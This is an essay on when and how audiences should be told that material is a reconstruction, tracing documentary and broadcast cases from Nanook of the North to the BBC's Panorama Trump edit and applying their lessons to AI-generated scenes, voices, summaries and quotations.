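# Disclosing reconstruction when AI presents material as authentic

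## What a reconstruction is and why audiences are told

A reconstruction is material made after an event to show or state what happened. Documentary makers have used reconstructions from the start. Robert Flaherty filmed Inuit hunters using the methods of a generation earlier for *Nanook of the North* (1922), and the makers of the British film *Night Mail* (1936) had postal workers sort letters on a sound stage dressed as a railway carriage. The observational filmmakers of the 1960s rejected the practice because they held that only unrehearsed action was honest. It returned in films such as Errol Morris's *The Thin Blue Line* (1988), about a man wrongly convicted of murdering a Dallas police officer. With generative AI, a producer no longer needs actors, a set or a camera, and can obtain a scene that looks photographed, a dead person's voice or a plausible quotation from a typed request.

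Disclosure means telling the audience that what they are seeing, hearing or reading is a reconstruction. The case for disclosure depends on what audiences assume pictures, recordings and quotations are.

### The terms

A *record* is material that a person or device captured or wrote at the time of an event, such as footage, a photograph, a recording or a transcript. A *reconstruction* is anything made afterwards to show or state what happened, by any means, including actors, animation, editing, writing or AI. A *reenactment* is a reconstruction in which people perform a past event for the camera or microphone.

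The film scholar Bill Nichols describes good examples of a record, a reenactment and a reconstruction in *Documentary Reenactments* (2014). Patricio Guzmán's *Chile, Obstinate Memory* contains the first two. The record is old footage of President Salvador Allende's motorcade, with four bodyguards trotting beside the limousine. For the reenactment, Guzmán filmed the bodyguards decades later, walking beside a small red car on an empty country road, each with a hand on the bodywork. The Australian film *His Mother's Voice* has no performers on screen. Its reconstruction is an animator's drawings of a bereaved mother's journey to the house where her son had just been shot.

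A *composite* is a scene, character or quotation assembled from several real ones and presented as one. For example, an editor makes a composite by joining half a sentence from Monday's interview to half a sentence from Thursday's and running the result as one answer. *Synthetic media* are images, video or sound that an AI system has generated or substantially altered. Squire (2025), in *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance*, gives the example of the documentary *On Top*. Its director, Haley Watson, wanted her subject, Jaime, to read old diary entries aloud, but Jaime had since transitioned and begun taking hormones, and Jaime's voice had changed. Watson used an AI tool to recreate the earlier voice.

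The diary in *On Top* is a record, but the sound of Jaime reading it is a reconstruction and also synthetic media. Such mixtures are common. In Clio Barnard's *The Arbor* (2010), actors lip-sync to genuine interview tapes, so only the soundtrack is a record. The terms therefore apply to each layer of a work, and it is rarely useful to ask whether a whole film is "real".

### Why photographs and film invite belief

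People have always treated a photograph of an event as stronger proof that it took place than a drawing. In *The Ontology of the Photographic Image*, first published in the 1940s, the French critic André Bazin (2004) traced the difference to how each picture is made. A painting is made by hand, so a viewer can always suspect the painter. A photograph forms automatically, and the photographer's personality enters only through the choice of subject and the purpose behind it. Bazin argued that this gives photography a "quality of credibility absent from all other picture-making". A careful drawing may tell us more about its subject than a blurred photograph does, but the photograph still persuades us that the subject was there. Bazin compared the link between a photograph and its subject to a fingerprint. Film theorists call such a link *indexical*, meaning that the subject itself helped to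 cause the image.

Viewers can infer less from this than they tend to assume. A camera had to be present at something, though not necessarily at the event they have in mind. Footage of actors performing a murder is a trace of the actors, not of a murder. The tie also doesn't settle what a picture means, as Nichols stresses. The automatic process has become more complex since Bazin wrote. Smartphones commonly merge several frames into one photograph, and IPTC (2024), the news industry's technical standards body, has a separate code for pictures made that way. With generative AI, the inference fails altogether, because an image can look photographic without a camera having been present at anything.

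Documentary strengthens the habit of believing images. Lanthier's *Do You Swear to Re-Enact the Truth?*, an essay on performed testimony, says that a documentary's audience "will assume authenticity, unless told otherwise". Lanthier also quotes Morris as saying that people believe images naturally and find it hard to suspend that belief.

### Nichols on recognition

Nichols's argument about reenactment starts from the indexical tie. A reenactment stands for an earlier event, and viewers have to understand that the event happened and that they are not watching it happen. Nichols borrows a comparison from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who observed that a playful nip between animals stands for a bite without meaning what a bite would mean. The game works only while both animals understand this. Viewers who mistake a reenactment for the event have been deceived, whatever the filmmaker intended.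 In *Going through the Motions*, a lecture to documentary makers in Zurich, Nichols (2016) expected such viewers to feel betrayed.

Once viewers know that they are watching a reenactment, they can no longer treat it as evidence of the event. It is, in Nichols's phrase, "not evidence but invention." It can still persuade and move them by giving a vivid sense of how things may have been from one person's point of view. Strictly speaking, viewers lose nothing they were entitled to, since the footage was never a record of the original event. The maker, however, loses the extra conviction that an unwary audience would have supplied. The hunts in *Nanook*, for example, are more suspenseful if the family's survival seems to depend on them during filming, and Flaherty did not disclose that they belonged to an earlier time.

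Nichols also sees a gain, however, because reenactments draw power from the gap between then and now. The bodyguards' walk beside the red car is moving because everyone can see that the president is not in it.

How much a maker has to tell the audience depends heavily on style. A caption would be redundant when Morris sends a malted milkshake tumbling through the night air in slow motion, or when Todd Haynes acts out the life of the singer Karen Carpenter with Barbie dolls. Realist dramatisation is the contentious kind, and Nichols considers it the hardest to tell apart from what it reenacts. Even there a filmmaker can make the status plain without a caption, as in *Touching the Void* (2003), where the two mountaineers who survived the ordeal recount it in a studio between the staged scenes. A photorealistic AI scene belongs in the contentious category, and it lacks the familiar actor's face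 that sometimes shows viewers a scene is staged.

Some filmmakers don't accept that viewers must know from the start. For *Client 9* (2010), Alex Gibney hired an actress to perform an interview with an escort who had asked for anonymity, and audiences took the actress for the escort until halfway through the film. Lanthier reports Gibney's defence that a witness filmed in shadow with an altered voice offers no guarantee of truth either, so viewers have only their trust in the filmmaker in both cases. That is correct about the testimony, but the images differ. Anyone can see that a silhouette conceals somebody, while viewers could not see that "Angelina" was an actress.

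### The implicit promise

Archival producers find and license the old material that documentaries use, so they have a direct interest in its authenticity. In its open letter *New Documentary Filmmaker Group Calls for Industry to Establish AI Guidelines*, the Archival Producers Alliance describes an "implicit promise to the audience" that what filmmakers present as authentic is authentic. Its members had begun to see AI-generated voices of historical figures that viewers would take for primary sources, generated "historical" pictures in place of real ones that somebody could have found, and invented newspaper headlines. The Alliance accepts that there can be good reasons to generate material, such as portraying people whom the archives left out, but it objects when the material is not identified as generated.

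This promise is informal, and filmmakers interpret it with some latitude. For *Honest Truths*, Aufderheide, Jaszi and Chandra (2009) interviewed 45 American documentary directors and television executives and found wide agreement on a duty to "honor the viewer's trust". But many of them also defended manipulating individual facts or sequences if this helped viewers grasp a story that was truthful overall. One interviewee made a commercial to go with the genuine soundtrack of a radio campaign advertisement, and had to remove the commercial after the broadcaster asked whether it was real.

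The words in that advertisement were accurate, but the pictures were still a breach, because the promise concerns what a thing is, not whether it is accurate. A reenactment that is right in every detail may still mislead an audience that takes it for footage, and a genuine recording may show someone lying. The European Commission (2026) makes a similar distinction between authenticity and truthfulness in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. An honest maker can therefore have a duty to tell the audience about a reconstruction even when it contains no errors.

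### Process labels and reconstruction labels

Most notices now attached to AI material are *process labels*, which describe how something was made. The usual example is "AI-generated". A *reconstruction label* is a notice that what the audience sees, hears or reads is not a record of the event, regardless of how it was made. People often make reconstructions because no record exists, but sometimes one does exist and the maker could not afford it or did not look for it.

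The two notices answer different questions, and neither answer can be worked out from the other.

| Material | Did the maker use AI? | Is it a record of the event? | Notice that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors reenact an event | No | No | Reconstruction label only |
| AI generates a scene of a real event | Yes | No | Both |
| AI removes noise from a genuine photograph | Yes | Yes | Process label, if any |
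| AI summarises a real document | Yes | No, although the document is one | Both, with a pointer to the document |

Process labels do not reveal that the actors' reenactment is a reconstruction. A crew that films it with a digital camera could accurately give the file the IPTC code for media captured "from a real-life source", since the actors and the camera are real. Every technical statement about the file would be true, but a viewer could still believe that someone had filmed the event itself.

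"Made with AI" and "reconstruction" are both accurate labels for an AI-generated scene of a past event, but "Made with AI" leaves open whether the software invented the scene or sharpened an existing picture of it. Not every AI-generated image needs a reconstruction label. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, one of the Commission's examples, doesn't need one because it is not presented as something that happened.

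Labeling a cleaned-up photograph can make a real scene seem invented. In 2024 Instagram marked a photograph of the Galata Tower in Istanbul "Made with AI" because the photographer had used an AI tool in Photoshop to remove a speck of dust, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024). The label was true of the process, but it must have suggested to many readers that the street scene was invented. Meta, which owns Instagram, found the same problem with other lightly edited posts and changed the wording to "AI info", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. Meta's current help page limits the visible label for material from third-party tools to posts with signals of AI creation and puts details of AI modification in a menu. The European Commission likewise exempts noise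 reduction from its marking rules, provided the substance stays the same. A photograph is still a record after software smooths the grain in its night sky, but if software supplies the features of a blurred face, it adds something the camera never captured, and the answer in the table changes for that part of the picture.

The summary is the least obvious of the four. The original document still exists, so a notice that no record exists would be false. But the summary was written afterwards, in different words, and covers only some of the contents, so a reader cannot cite it as the document. The same would be true if a clerk had written it. Readers also learn from the process label that a machine chose the words, which affects the kinds of error they should look out for.

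Experiments so far give little reason to expect that audiences will reliably draw the right conclusion from a process label alone. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts whose images were both AI-generated and misleading. In the second of their two experiments, a notice that AI had generated the image lowered belief in the post by 0.18 standard deviations, and a warning that the image could mislead lowered it by 0.14. Participants treated information about process as information about truth, which did no harm there because every image was misleading. But Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that AI labels also made people doubt headlines that were true or written by humans. In the two experiments on political images in *It Works When It Works*,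 AI labels changed what people believed about how an image was made but had no effect on whether they thought it was true. People may respond differently to labels on headlines and on images. Still, a publisher who prints only "AI-generated" cannot know whether readers will infer that the event is fictitious or infer nothing about it.

### Three kinds of AI material

AI material that can pass for a record falls into three kinds. The first is generated scenes and voices, which most resemble filmed reenactments, so the older conventions for reenactment apply to them most directly. The second is altered records, such as restored footage, retouched photographs and cleaned-up recordings. These start as evidence, and it is hard to decide at what point alteration stops them from being evidence. The third is written summaries and quotations. Documentary practice offers less guidance on these because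 they have no photographic look that could mislead people. Readers trust them because of the source they name and, in the case of quotations, because they take words between quotation marks to be words that somebody spoke or wrote. A quotation that an AI system composed is a reconstruction presented as a record, even if it states the speaker's views fairly.

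## How television and documentary settled rules for reenactment

Filmmakers staged events for decades before anyone wrote rules on when to disclose it. Most of the rules broadcasters now apply came from television, usually after outsiders discovered that a network had aired staged material. Documentary directors mainly contributed techniques for making a reenactment recognizable without a caption.

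### Staging without notice

Robert Flaherty shot *Nanook of the North* (1922) among the Inuit of northern Quebec with money from a fur company. A hunter named Allakariallak played Nanook, and the women who played his wives were not his wives. An ordinary igloo was too small and dark for the camera, so the builders made a larger one and cut part of it away to let in daylight. In one scene a trader plays a gramophone and Nanook bites the record as if the machine were new to him, though Allakariallak knew what it was. Inuit hunters used rifles by the 1920s, but Flaherty asked them to use harpoons. By his own account, when a harpooned walrus began dragging the men toward the sea, they shouted to him to fetch the rifle, and he kept filming.

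The film's subtitle promised "life and love in the actual Arctic", and no title card mentioned the rifles. The film made money and Flaherty suffered no penalty. No regulator existed to impose one, and critics did not yet speak of "documentary" as a kind of film with its own duties. Flaherty's defenders point out that the Inuit cast knew what they were doing, helped to plan the scenes and were performing things their parents had really done. That answers the charge of invention, but a viewer in New York could still have mistaken the harpoon hunt for ordinary life in 1922. *Nanook* produced no rule at the time, but later critics drew from it the rule that filmmakers who revive a past way of life should tell viewers that it is past.

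John Grierson, the Scottish producer who popularized the word "documentary", defined the form as the "creative treatment of actuality". Aufderheide and colleagues observe that he used the phrase to cover everything from reenactment to government propaganda. The scholar Brian Winston and others have criticized the phrase for letting filmmakers leave their ethical choices unexamined.

Time Inc.'s *The March of Time* began in 1931 as a radio program in which actors spoke the words of public figures, and from 1935 to 1951 it ran as a film series in cinemas. The films combined newsreel footage with scenes in which actors, or the people in the news themselves, reenacted events. For *Inside Nazi Germany* (1938), the producers had genuine footage from Germany, but it showed little of the repression the commentary described, so they staged additional scenes in the New York area.

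Radio listeners had at least been able to reason that a president would not come to a studio to repeat his own remarks, although the White House still objected to the imitation of Franklin Roosevelt. In the cinema, staged shots looked like newsreel shots, the same narrator spoke over both, and usually no caption separated them. Henry Luce, Time's co-founder, defended the method as "fakery in allegiance to the truth". The film industry gave the series a special Academy Award, and Orson Welles parodied it in *Citizen Kane* (1941).

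Luce defended reenactment on the grounds of accuracy, but viewers can still mistake an accurate reenactment for real footage. The television networks came to reject his position in their news divisions. Jon Else, a filmmaker who advised Aufderheide and colleagues, compared the networks' written standards and found that they typically forbid producers to restage events at all.

### Reenacting a claim

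Errol Morris's *The Thin Blue Line* (1988) is about the shooting of Robert Wood, a Dallas police officer, in November 1976. Randall Adams went to prison for the murder, largely because of testimony from David Harris, a teenager who had spent that day with him, and from people who had driven past the scene. Morris staged the shooting repeatedly. Each staging follows the account of whoever is speaking, so details such as who was driving and where Wood's partner stood change between versions.

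Morris used no captions. Viewers could tell the scenes were staged because the versions contradict one another, so they cannot all be footage, and because the slow motion and close-ups look nothing like a police recording. Morris has described the stagings as illustrations of what witnesses claimed, not of what he believed had happened.

A Texas court overturned Adams's conviction in March 1989, and Adams went free. Morris's evidence, rather than the reenactments, freed him. Morris had found serious faults in the witnesses' testimony and had recorded Harris coming close to a confession. He had only sound for that last interview, and he played it over pictures of a tape recorder. Viewers can therefore easily tell that the film's most important piece of evidence is a recording, and just as easily that the shootings are reenacted.

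The film received no Oscar nomination, which many in the field attributed partly to the staging. It nevertheless established a use for reenactment that Luce's argument did not allow for. A director can reenact a claim, even a false one, as long as the audience can tell whose claim it is.

### ABC's simulation and the networks' retreat

Four months after Adams's release, ABC News dramatized a claim without saying who had made it. The State Department suspended Felix Bloch, a senior American diplomat suspected of spying for the Soviet Union, and about a month later the suspicions leaked to ABC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Bloch Watch’ by Media, FBI Has a Surreal Air*. The department then confirmed that the FBI was investigating him. On July 21, 1989, the network's evening news showed a man resembling Bloch handing a briefcase to a Soviet agent. The footage was grainy and had the cross-hairs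 and running clock of a surveillance camera, but ABC had filmed it with performers.

ABC had meant to label the scene "simulation" on screen and blamed a production error for the omission. The anchor, Peter Jennings, later apologized on air. A label would have fixed only part of the problem, because the scene showed Bloch as a spy, which the FBI had not been able to prove. French agents had watched him leave a bag with a Soviet contact after dinner in Paris, but Bloch said it contained stamps, and prosecutors never charged him.

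A poll by the newspaper company Times Mirror (1989) found that 33% of Americans had seen the simulation or heard about the row over it, but only 17% could identify Bloch, the suspect. *Viewers Found to Confuse TV Entertainment With News*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the poll covered 1,250 adults between August 10 and 13, with a margin of error of four points. Asked about reenactments on news programs, 49% approved if the program labeled them properly and 44% disapproved even then. That gap is small for a poll of this size, so it is safest to say the public was split. The difference by age was clearer, with 64% of those under thirty approving, compared with 35% of those aged fifty and over.

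The question was about approval and did not test whether viewers recognized a labeled simulation, which later experiments on labeled staging have tried to measure. But the same poll gave reason to doubt that they did. Half of the respondents classed *America's Most Wanted*, a crime program built on reenactments, as news, and 28% as entertainment. Among people under thirty, 65% called it news.

Other networks also used actors, CBS regularly on *Saturday Night With Connie Chung* and NBC News on three broadcasts of a magazine program called *Yesterday, Today & Tomorrow*. In November 1989 NBC announced that its news division would stop using re-creations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NBC to Drop News Show Re-Creations* (1989), the decision apparently followed research showing that the technique confused viewers. The research covered programs across the television industry, not just NBC's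 own. "If viewers are confused, the answer is simple," said Michael Gartner, the president of NBC News. Another NBC News executive, Tom Ross, conceded that criticism from respected figures in the business had also played a part. NBC gave no figures for the confusion, so outsiders could not judge how much the research had added to the pressure from colleagues.

NBC moved the program to its entertainment division instead of canceling it. The division's president pointed to the success of reenactments on *Unsolved Mysteries*. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *Just the Facts, Please*, welcomed the move and criticized CBS for having no plans to follow. Yet the Times Mirror figures suggest that the transfer protected NBC's newsroom better than it protected the audience, because viewers who took *America's Most Wanted* for news were not judging by which division produced it. The same loophole existed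 twenty years later, when filmmakers told Aufderheide and colleagues that their networks had written standards for news but ran documentaries through their entertainment divisions, where the standards did not apply.

Still, the principle from 1989 that news programs should not normally stage current events, even with a caption, has lasted. At about the same time, CBS faced a more serious accusation about its war reporting. The Los Angeles Times' *CBS's Afghan War Footage Called a Fake* relayed a *New York Post* report that a cameraman had staged guerrilla sabotage in Afghanistan and passed off a Pakistani jet on a training run as a Soviet bomber attacking villages. Labeling the scenes "simulation" would not have fixed the problem, because they were worth broadcasting only if they were real.

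### A rigged test and an invented smuggler

Gartner was still running NBC News when its magazine program *Dateline* broadcast "Waiting to Explode?" on November 17, 1992. The report argued that some General Motors pickup trucks were dangerous because their fuel tanks sat outside the main frame, where a side collision could rupture them. To illustrate this, *Dateline* showed a car hitting one of the trucks and a fire breaking out.

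The contractors who ran the test had attached small rocket igniters under the truck and set them off at the moment of impact, to make sure any spilled fuel would burn. *Dateline* called the crashes "unscientific" demonstrations but did not mention the igniters. General Motors' investigators tracked down the wrecked trucks, and the company sued in February 1993. The next day the program's presenters read out a long retraction and apology. NBC paid about $2 million toward the cost of General Motors' investigation, and Gartner resigned in March.

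The case lies at the edge of what reenactment rules cover, because the crash was real and the footage recorded it. But viewers could not know that the crew had arranged the fire, and they naturally took it as an effect of the truck's design. The retraction didn't settle whether the trucks were safe. A Georgia jury had just found General Motors liable for a teenager's death in one of them, though an appeal court later overturned that verdict. Even if *Dateline* was right about the trucks, the footage was no better as evidence. The resulting rule is that a producer who intervenes to bring about a result must disclose the intervention, and a vague word such as "unscientific" is not enough. The commercial damage was light. By 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *CNN, Time Both Retract Story on Nerve Gas Use* reported that *Dateline* had recovered from its apology and had outstanding ratings.

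A similar case in Britain ended up before a regulator. In October 1996 the ITV network showed *The Connection*, a Carlton Television documentary about a new route for smuggling heroin from Colombia to London. Viewers saw a courier, or "mule", swallow packages of the drug and fly to Britain with them. They also saw an interview, at a secret location, with a masked man whom the program introduced as a senior member of the Cali drug cartel.

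In May 1998 *The Guardian* reported that much of this was false. The supposed cartel boss had no such position, and the producer had filmed the interview in his own hotel room. The film presented two trips by the courier, filmed months apart, as a single journey, and the program-makers had paid for his travel. British immigration officers had turned him back at Heathrow, though the film implied that he had got through. Carlton commissioned an inquiry, which upheld most of the newspaper's account. In December 1998 the Independent Television Commission, which licensed commercial broadcasters in Britain, fined Carlton £2 million.

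The film had performers, a script of sorts and a real subject in the drug trade, which was everything a reenactment would have needed. If Carlton had called it a dramatization, it would have had to show its evidence for the new smuggling route, and the weakness of that evidence would have been much easier to see. In the United States, CBS's *60 Minutes* also aired a report built on the footage and had to apologize to its viewers. A broadcaster that buys in material therefore has a duty to find out whether it records real events, because the audience trusts the program it is watching and has usually never heard of the supplier.

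### What filmmakers told researchers in 2009

The rules behind the Carlton fine applied to British license holders. Independent documentary makers in the United States had no such regulator and no code of their own, so Aufderheide and colleagues interviewed them about how they made these decisions. The interviewees included 41 directors or producer-directors with at least two national releases and four executive producers at television organizations. The interviews, mostly by phone, lasted about an hour and began with open questions about recent ethical difficulties, and everyone could ask for anonymity. The study reports what "many" or "some" people said without counts, and it relies on filmmakers' accounts of their own conduct, so it is better evidence of how they reasoned than of how often they staged things.

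Many of the filmmakers interviewed treated restaging trivial actions, such as asking a subject to walk through a door again, as part of the job, with no bearing on whether the story was honest. Others went further and moved real events to suit the shoot. One director asked her subjects to hold an annual event earlier in the year than usual. She reasoned that the conversation she wanted to film would take place in that city at some point, so the date made no difference to the "larger truth". Another thought staging was acceptable as long as people did what they would normally be doing. When interviewees had to defend an inaccuracy, they often appealed to a similar "higher truth". According to the study, this idea had no tests or definitions, so nobody could check whether a scene was true in that sense.

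Filmmakers agreed much more about re-creations of past events, which they used regularly. They widely believed that audiences must somehow be made aware that they are watching a re-creation. Stanley Nelson, who makes historical documentaries, said a director has to be "99.9 percent sure that people will know". Sound drew less attention. Most saw no harm in adding birdsong to a scene, but a few objected to adding gunshots, since gunfire changes what a viewer thinks happened.

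Filmmakers disagreed about using old footage in place of missing pictures. Louis Massiah argued that a documentary may end up in schools and libraries as a historical document, so its archive footage has to come from the time and place it appears to show. Another filmmaker, whose subject had lost his family and had no photographs of them, bought flea-market home movies showing a similar house and a boy of the right age. He used them in the film without comment and supposed that 99 percent of the audience believed they were watching the man's own childhood. He admitted that this was in a sense deceptive but did not regret it.

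The same director could be strict in one case and relaxed in another. Peter Miller insisted on pictures from the exact day and place when the subject was the Holocaust, partly because any error would help those who deny it. But he saw no need to announce that a blurry figure in an old photograph was not the man under discussion. Else had once replaced a baseball game on a television set in the background of a shot because he could not license the original broadcast, and he called this the most deliberate falsification of his career. His test was "Does the audience know what it's getting?" The flea-market film fails that test badly. Miller's blurry figure may fail it too, but the mistake matters less, and some of the interviewees seem to have been considering how much a viewer's mistake would matter.

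### The BBC's rule

Broadcasters' written rules leave less of that judgment to the director. The BBC's current Editorial Guidelines replaced the 2019 edition on September 1, 2025, and put more emphasis on how program-makers should use AI, as the trade paper Broadcast reported in *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. Paragraph 3.4.30 covers reconstructions and combines the lessons of the earlier scandals.

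First, a reconstruction needs a substantial basis in verifiable evidence. A producer must be able to point to the transcript, witness or court finding behind each important action on screen. Labeling an invented scene would not satisfy this requirement. Second, the audience must be able to recognize the reconstruction from cues, such as a caption, a line from the presenter, or the style of picture and sound. Third, the reconstruction should have a clear beginning and end. The end matters as much as the beginning, because viewers who are unsure when the acting stopped may doubt the genuine footage that follows.

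BBC news programs should not normally reconstruct current events. On the day of an event, the evidence is usually incomplete, real footage may still surface, and news viewers expect the pictures to be real. The rule allows exceptions. For more than thirty years, the BBC's *Crimewatch* reenacted recent crimes to encourage witnesses to come forward. Its presenters told viewers that the scenes were reenactments, and the police supplied the facts.

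The older cases fare differently when one holds them against these requirements.

| Case | Evidence that others could check | Recognizable to viewers | Clear start and end | Current event in news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nanook of the North* | Partly, from Inuit memory | No | No | No |
| *The March of Time* | Varied by scene | Often not | No | Yes |
| *The Thin Blue Line* | Yes, as testimony | Yes, through style | Yes | No |
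| ABC's Bloch report | No, for the handover of secrets | No | No | Yes |
| *The Connection* | No | No | No | No, a documentary |

The table leaves out *Dateline*'s truck because the crash did not restage anything, so a rule for reconstructions does not really cover it. The crash breached a more general principle, which Australia's public broadcaster, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, uses as its main rule: factual content must not materially mislead the audience, which may sometimes require a label or other explanation. That rule covers the igniters and the flea-market home movies as well as a staged murder. But it leaves producers to work out what would mislead, while the BBC's paragraph specifies what to check during editing. Producers would be better off with both.

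American public television depends more on the individual filmmaker. Aufderheide and colleagues point out that even people who produce for PBS, the main public network, are typically independent contractors. They may not learn a broadcaster's standards until they deliver the film, when a scene that breaks them is expensive to replace. Some of the filmmakers interviewed were still grateful for the fact-checkers, who at times resisted pressure from their own networks to exaggerate the drama.

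### The objection that labels spoil the film

Many directors accept the duty to be honest but still dislike labeling reenactments, because a caption reminds viewers of the production when the director wants them absorbed in the story. Miller said nothing about the blurry figure because a disclaimer "would ruin the scene". The flea-market filmmaker reasoned similarly, and added that making a good film was already hard enough.

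Another, more ambitious objection is that a stylized reenactment can bring out something the records do not contain, and Morris's work is the best argument for it. No camera recorded Wood's murder. By staging the witnesses' contradictory testimony, Morris made viewers examine what each witness could have seen from a passing car at night, which they might not have done if they had watched interviews alone. On this view, a caption over each scene would be both unnecessary and misleading, because it would suggest that the film was offering one authorized version of events.

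Morris, however, already does what the rule requires. The BBC's paragraph and Nelson's standard both require that viewers know a scene is a reenactment, but neither requires a caption. *The Thin Blue Line* makes sure that viewers know. Its effect depends on this, because a viewer who mistook one of the stagings for footage would think it settled the case.

Style, however, is a less dependable signal than its advocates assume. Grainy pictures in a feature documentary may suggest memory or imagination, but ABC used grain, cross-hairs and a clock to make its Bloch scene look like genuine surveillance footage. A visual cue is useful only if real footage of that kind of event would lack it. When a director makes a reenactment look like a recording, it is safer to identify it in words.

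Miller's complaint is harder to dismiss, because a caption does weaken a scene, though some scenes more than others. A reenactment that is gripping because it is well written and well performed can still work after a line of text at the start. If it would fail once viewers knew it was a reenactment, its force came from their mistake, and the director is asking to keep a reaction they did not knowingly give. The home movies are a case of this kind. A sentence from the narrator explaining that the family's own pictures had been lost would have taken some warmth from the scene, but it would also have told viewers the saddest fact in it.

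### The conventions

The cases and codes yield ten conventions. The first four are the BBC's, and the others come from the cases, the filmmakers and the Australian standard.

1. Base a reconstruction on evidence that someone else can check.
2. Make sure that viewers can recognize it as a reconstruction, through words or through style. If it looks the way a real recording would look, use words.
3. Make clear where it begins and where it ends.
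4. Do not normally reconstruct current events in news programs, even with a label.
5. Do not give a reconstruction the marks of a record, such as a surveillance camera's clock or the grain of old film, if viewers could take them as proof that it is genuine.
6. When the facts are in dispute, show whose account the reconstruction follows, and do not stage an allegation as though it were established.
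7. Disclose any intervention that helped to produce the result on screen, in terms specific enough for viewers to discount it.
8. Say so when genuine material from another time, place or person stands in for what is missing, if viewers would otherwise draw a false conclusion that matters to the story.
9. Restage routine actions without notice only when nothing in the story depends on them.
10. Check material that comes from outside suppliers by the same standards, since the duty to the audience falls on whoever presents it.

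## Composite scenes, characters and edited speech

Most of these conventions deal with staged material. A composite can mislead people without any staging, even when every part of it is genuine. When an editor cuts straight from one shot to another, or a writer gives three people's remarks to one man, the audience infers that the parts belong together. Nobody can test that inference by checking each part separately.

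Around 1920 the Soviet director Lev Kuleshov filmed two actors meeting in Moscow, cut in a shot of the White House in Washington, and found that viewers took it all for one place. Directors of fiction have used this effect ever since, and audiences don't mind if a front door and the hallway behind it were filmed in different buildings. Viewers of a documentary, however, may take the same kind of edit as factual.

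### Footage of different events

*Mighty Times: The Children's March* won the Academy Award for the best short documentary of 2004. It tells how schoolchildren in Birmingham, Alabama, marched against segregation in 1963. Its director, Bobby Houston, and producer, Robert Hudson, shot new scenes with vintage cameras and old film stock to blend them with archive footage. They called the method "faux doc". In one version, sprocket holes along the edges of the picture mark the staged scenes, and a disclaimer explains them. Academy voters saw a version without the sprocket holes or the disclaimer. The filmmakers said that the cable network HBO had asked them to leave the markers out, which HBO denied.

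The producer of a rival nominee complained, and the Academy asked Jon Else, who had worked on the civil rights series *Eyes on the Prize*, to review the film. Else also found that some of the genuine archive footage showed the wrong events, a problem that drew less attention than the reenactments. Shots of the 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles and of the school desegregation crisis in Little Rock, Arkansas, appeared among scenes of Birmingham, and ordinary viewers would have taken them for Birmingham too.

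Else accepted that the Birmingham story had unfolded as the film portrayed it, and he objected only to the evidence on screen. The wrong footage may also have changed the story a little, because 34 people died in the Watts riot, whereas the organizers in Birmingham had trained the children in nonviolence. The sprocket holes marked only the staged scenes, so they would not have alerted viewers to the Watts footage. The Academy let the award stand because its rules allowed reenactments, according to the NZ Herald's *Oscar complaints under review*, but it said it might change those rules.

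Natural history programs join footage in this way more often, and with less at stake. In 2011 the BBC series *Frozen Planet* showed the Arctic slopes where pregnant polar bears dig their dens, then a mother in a den with newborn cubs. The crew had filmed the mother and cubs in a Dutch animal park. When newspapers objected, the BBC replied that it had worded the commentary carefully to avoid misleading viewers and had explained the filming on its website. David Attenborough, the narrator, said that filming in a wild den would have endangered the cubs or the cameraman, and that mentioning a zoo mid-scene would have spoiled the atmosphere.

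The danger is a good reason to film in a zoo, but it doesn't affect whether to tell viewers. Careful narration is also a weak defense, because the cut from the slope to the den misled people regardless of the wording. Still, viewers learned correct information about polar bears, since wild females do give birth in snow dens. They were wrong only about which bear they were watching and what the crew had managed to film.

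### The BBC's rule on intercutting and restaging

In paragraph 3.4.25 of its Editorial Guidelines, part of *Section 3* on accuracy, the BBC accepts that makers intervene in nearly every recorded program and asks them to consider both the intention and the effect of what they do. They may normally use cutaways and shots that introduce an interviewee, and may ask people to repeat insignificant actions.

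In news and factual programs, producers should not normally restage events significant to the narrative. They also should not intercut shots if the juxtaposition creates a materially misleading impression of events. Both restrictions exempt techniques that the producer clearly signals to the audience, and reconstructions, which must meet the separate requirements of paragraph 3.4.30. The last sentence of 3.4.25 has no exception: commentary and editing must "never" give a materially misleading impression of events or of a contribution, meaning what somebody says or does in the program.

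A lot depends on the word "materially". The Watts footage seems to fail that test, because the film was about what happened in one city. The polar bear den is arguable, and the same chapter allows different standards of accuracy for, say, news and nature programs. The paragraph is most useful for its focus on effect, since a producer can't satisfy it by showing that every shot is authentic or that nobody meant any harm.

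### Panorama and the Trump speech

On January 6, 2021, Donald Trump addressed supporters near the White House shortly before a crowd stormed the Capitol. In October 2024, a week before the presidential election, the BBC's *Panorama* showed a documentary, "Trump: A Second Chance?", that included 12 seconds of the speech. Trump had told the crowd that they would walk down to the Capitol and cheer on members of Congress. Later, while complaining about the election, he had told them to "fight like hell". *Panorama* ran the remarks together, although nearly 55 minutes separated them, according to Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026). The edited remarks sounded like a single call to go to the Capitol and fight.

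The edit became a scandal a year later, when the *Daily Telegraph* published a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC on editorial standards. Prescott pointed out that the same program followed the clip with footage of men marching toward the Capitol, as if they were responding to Trump, when they had set off before the speech began. On November 9, 2025, the BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and the chief executive of BBC News, Deborah Turness, both resigned. The memo also accused the BBC of bias on other subjects, so the edit was not the only criticism they faced.

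The BBC apologized and acknowledged that the splice made Trump seem to urge violence directly, according to the Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026), but it denies defaming him. Trump sued for $10 billion in December 2025. On November 10, 2026, Jeffrey Kuntz, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed an unfair trade practices claim but let the defamation claim proceed, without ruling on its merits. Kuntz wrote that the edit was "not trimming around the edges but creating something different" from the speech, as Reed (2026) reported in *Judge rebukes Trump lawyers for deposition caveat in BBC lawsuit*.

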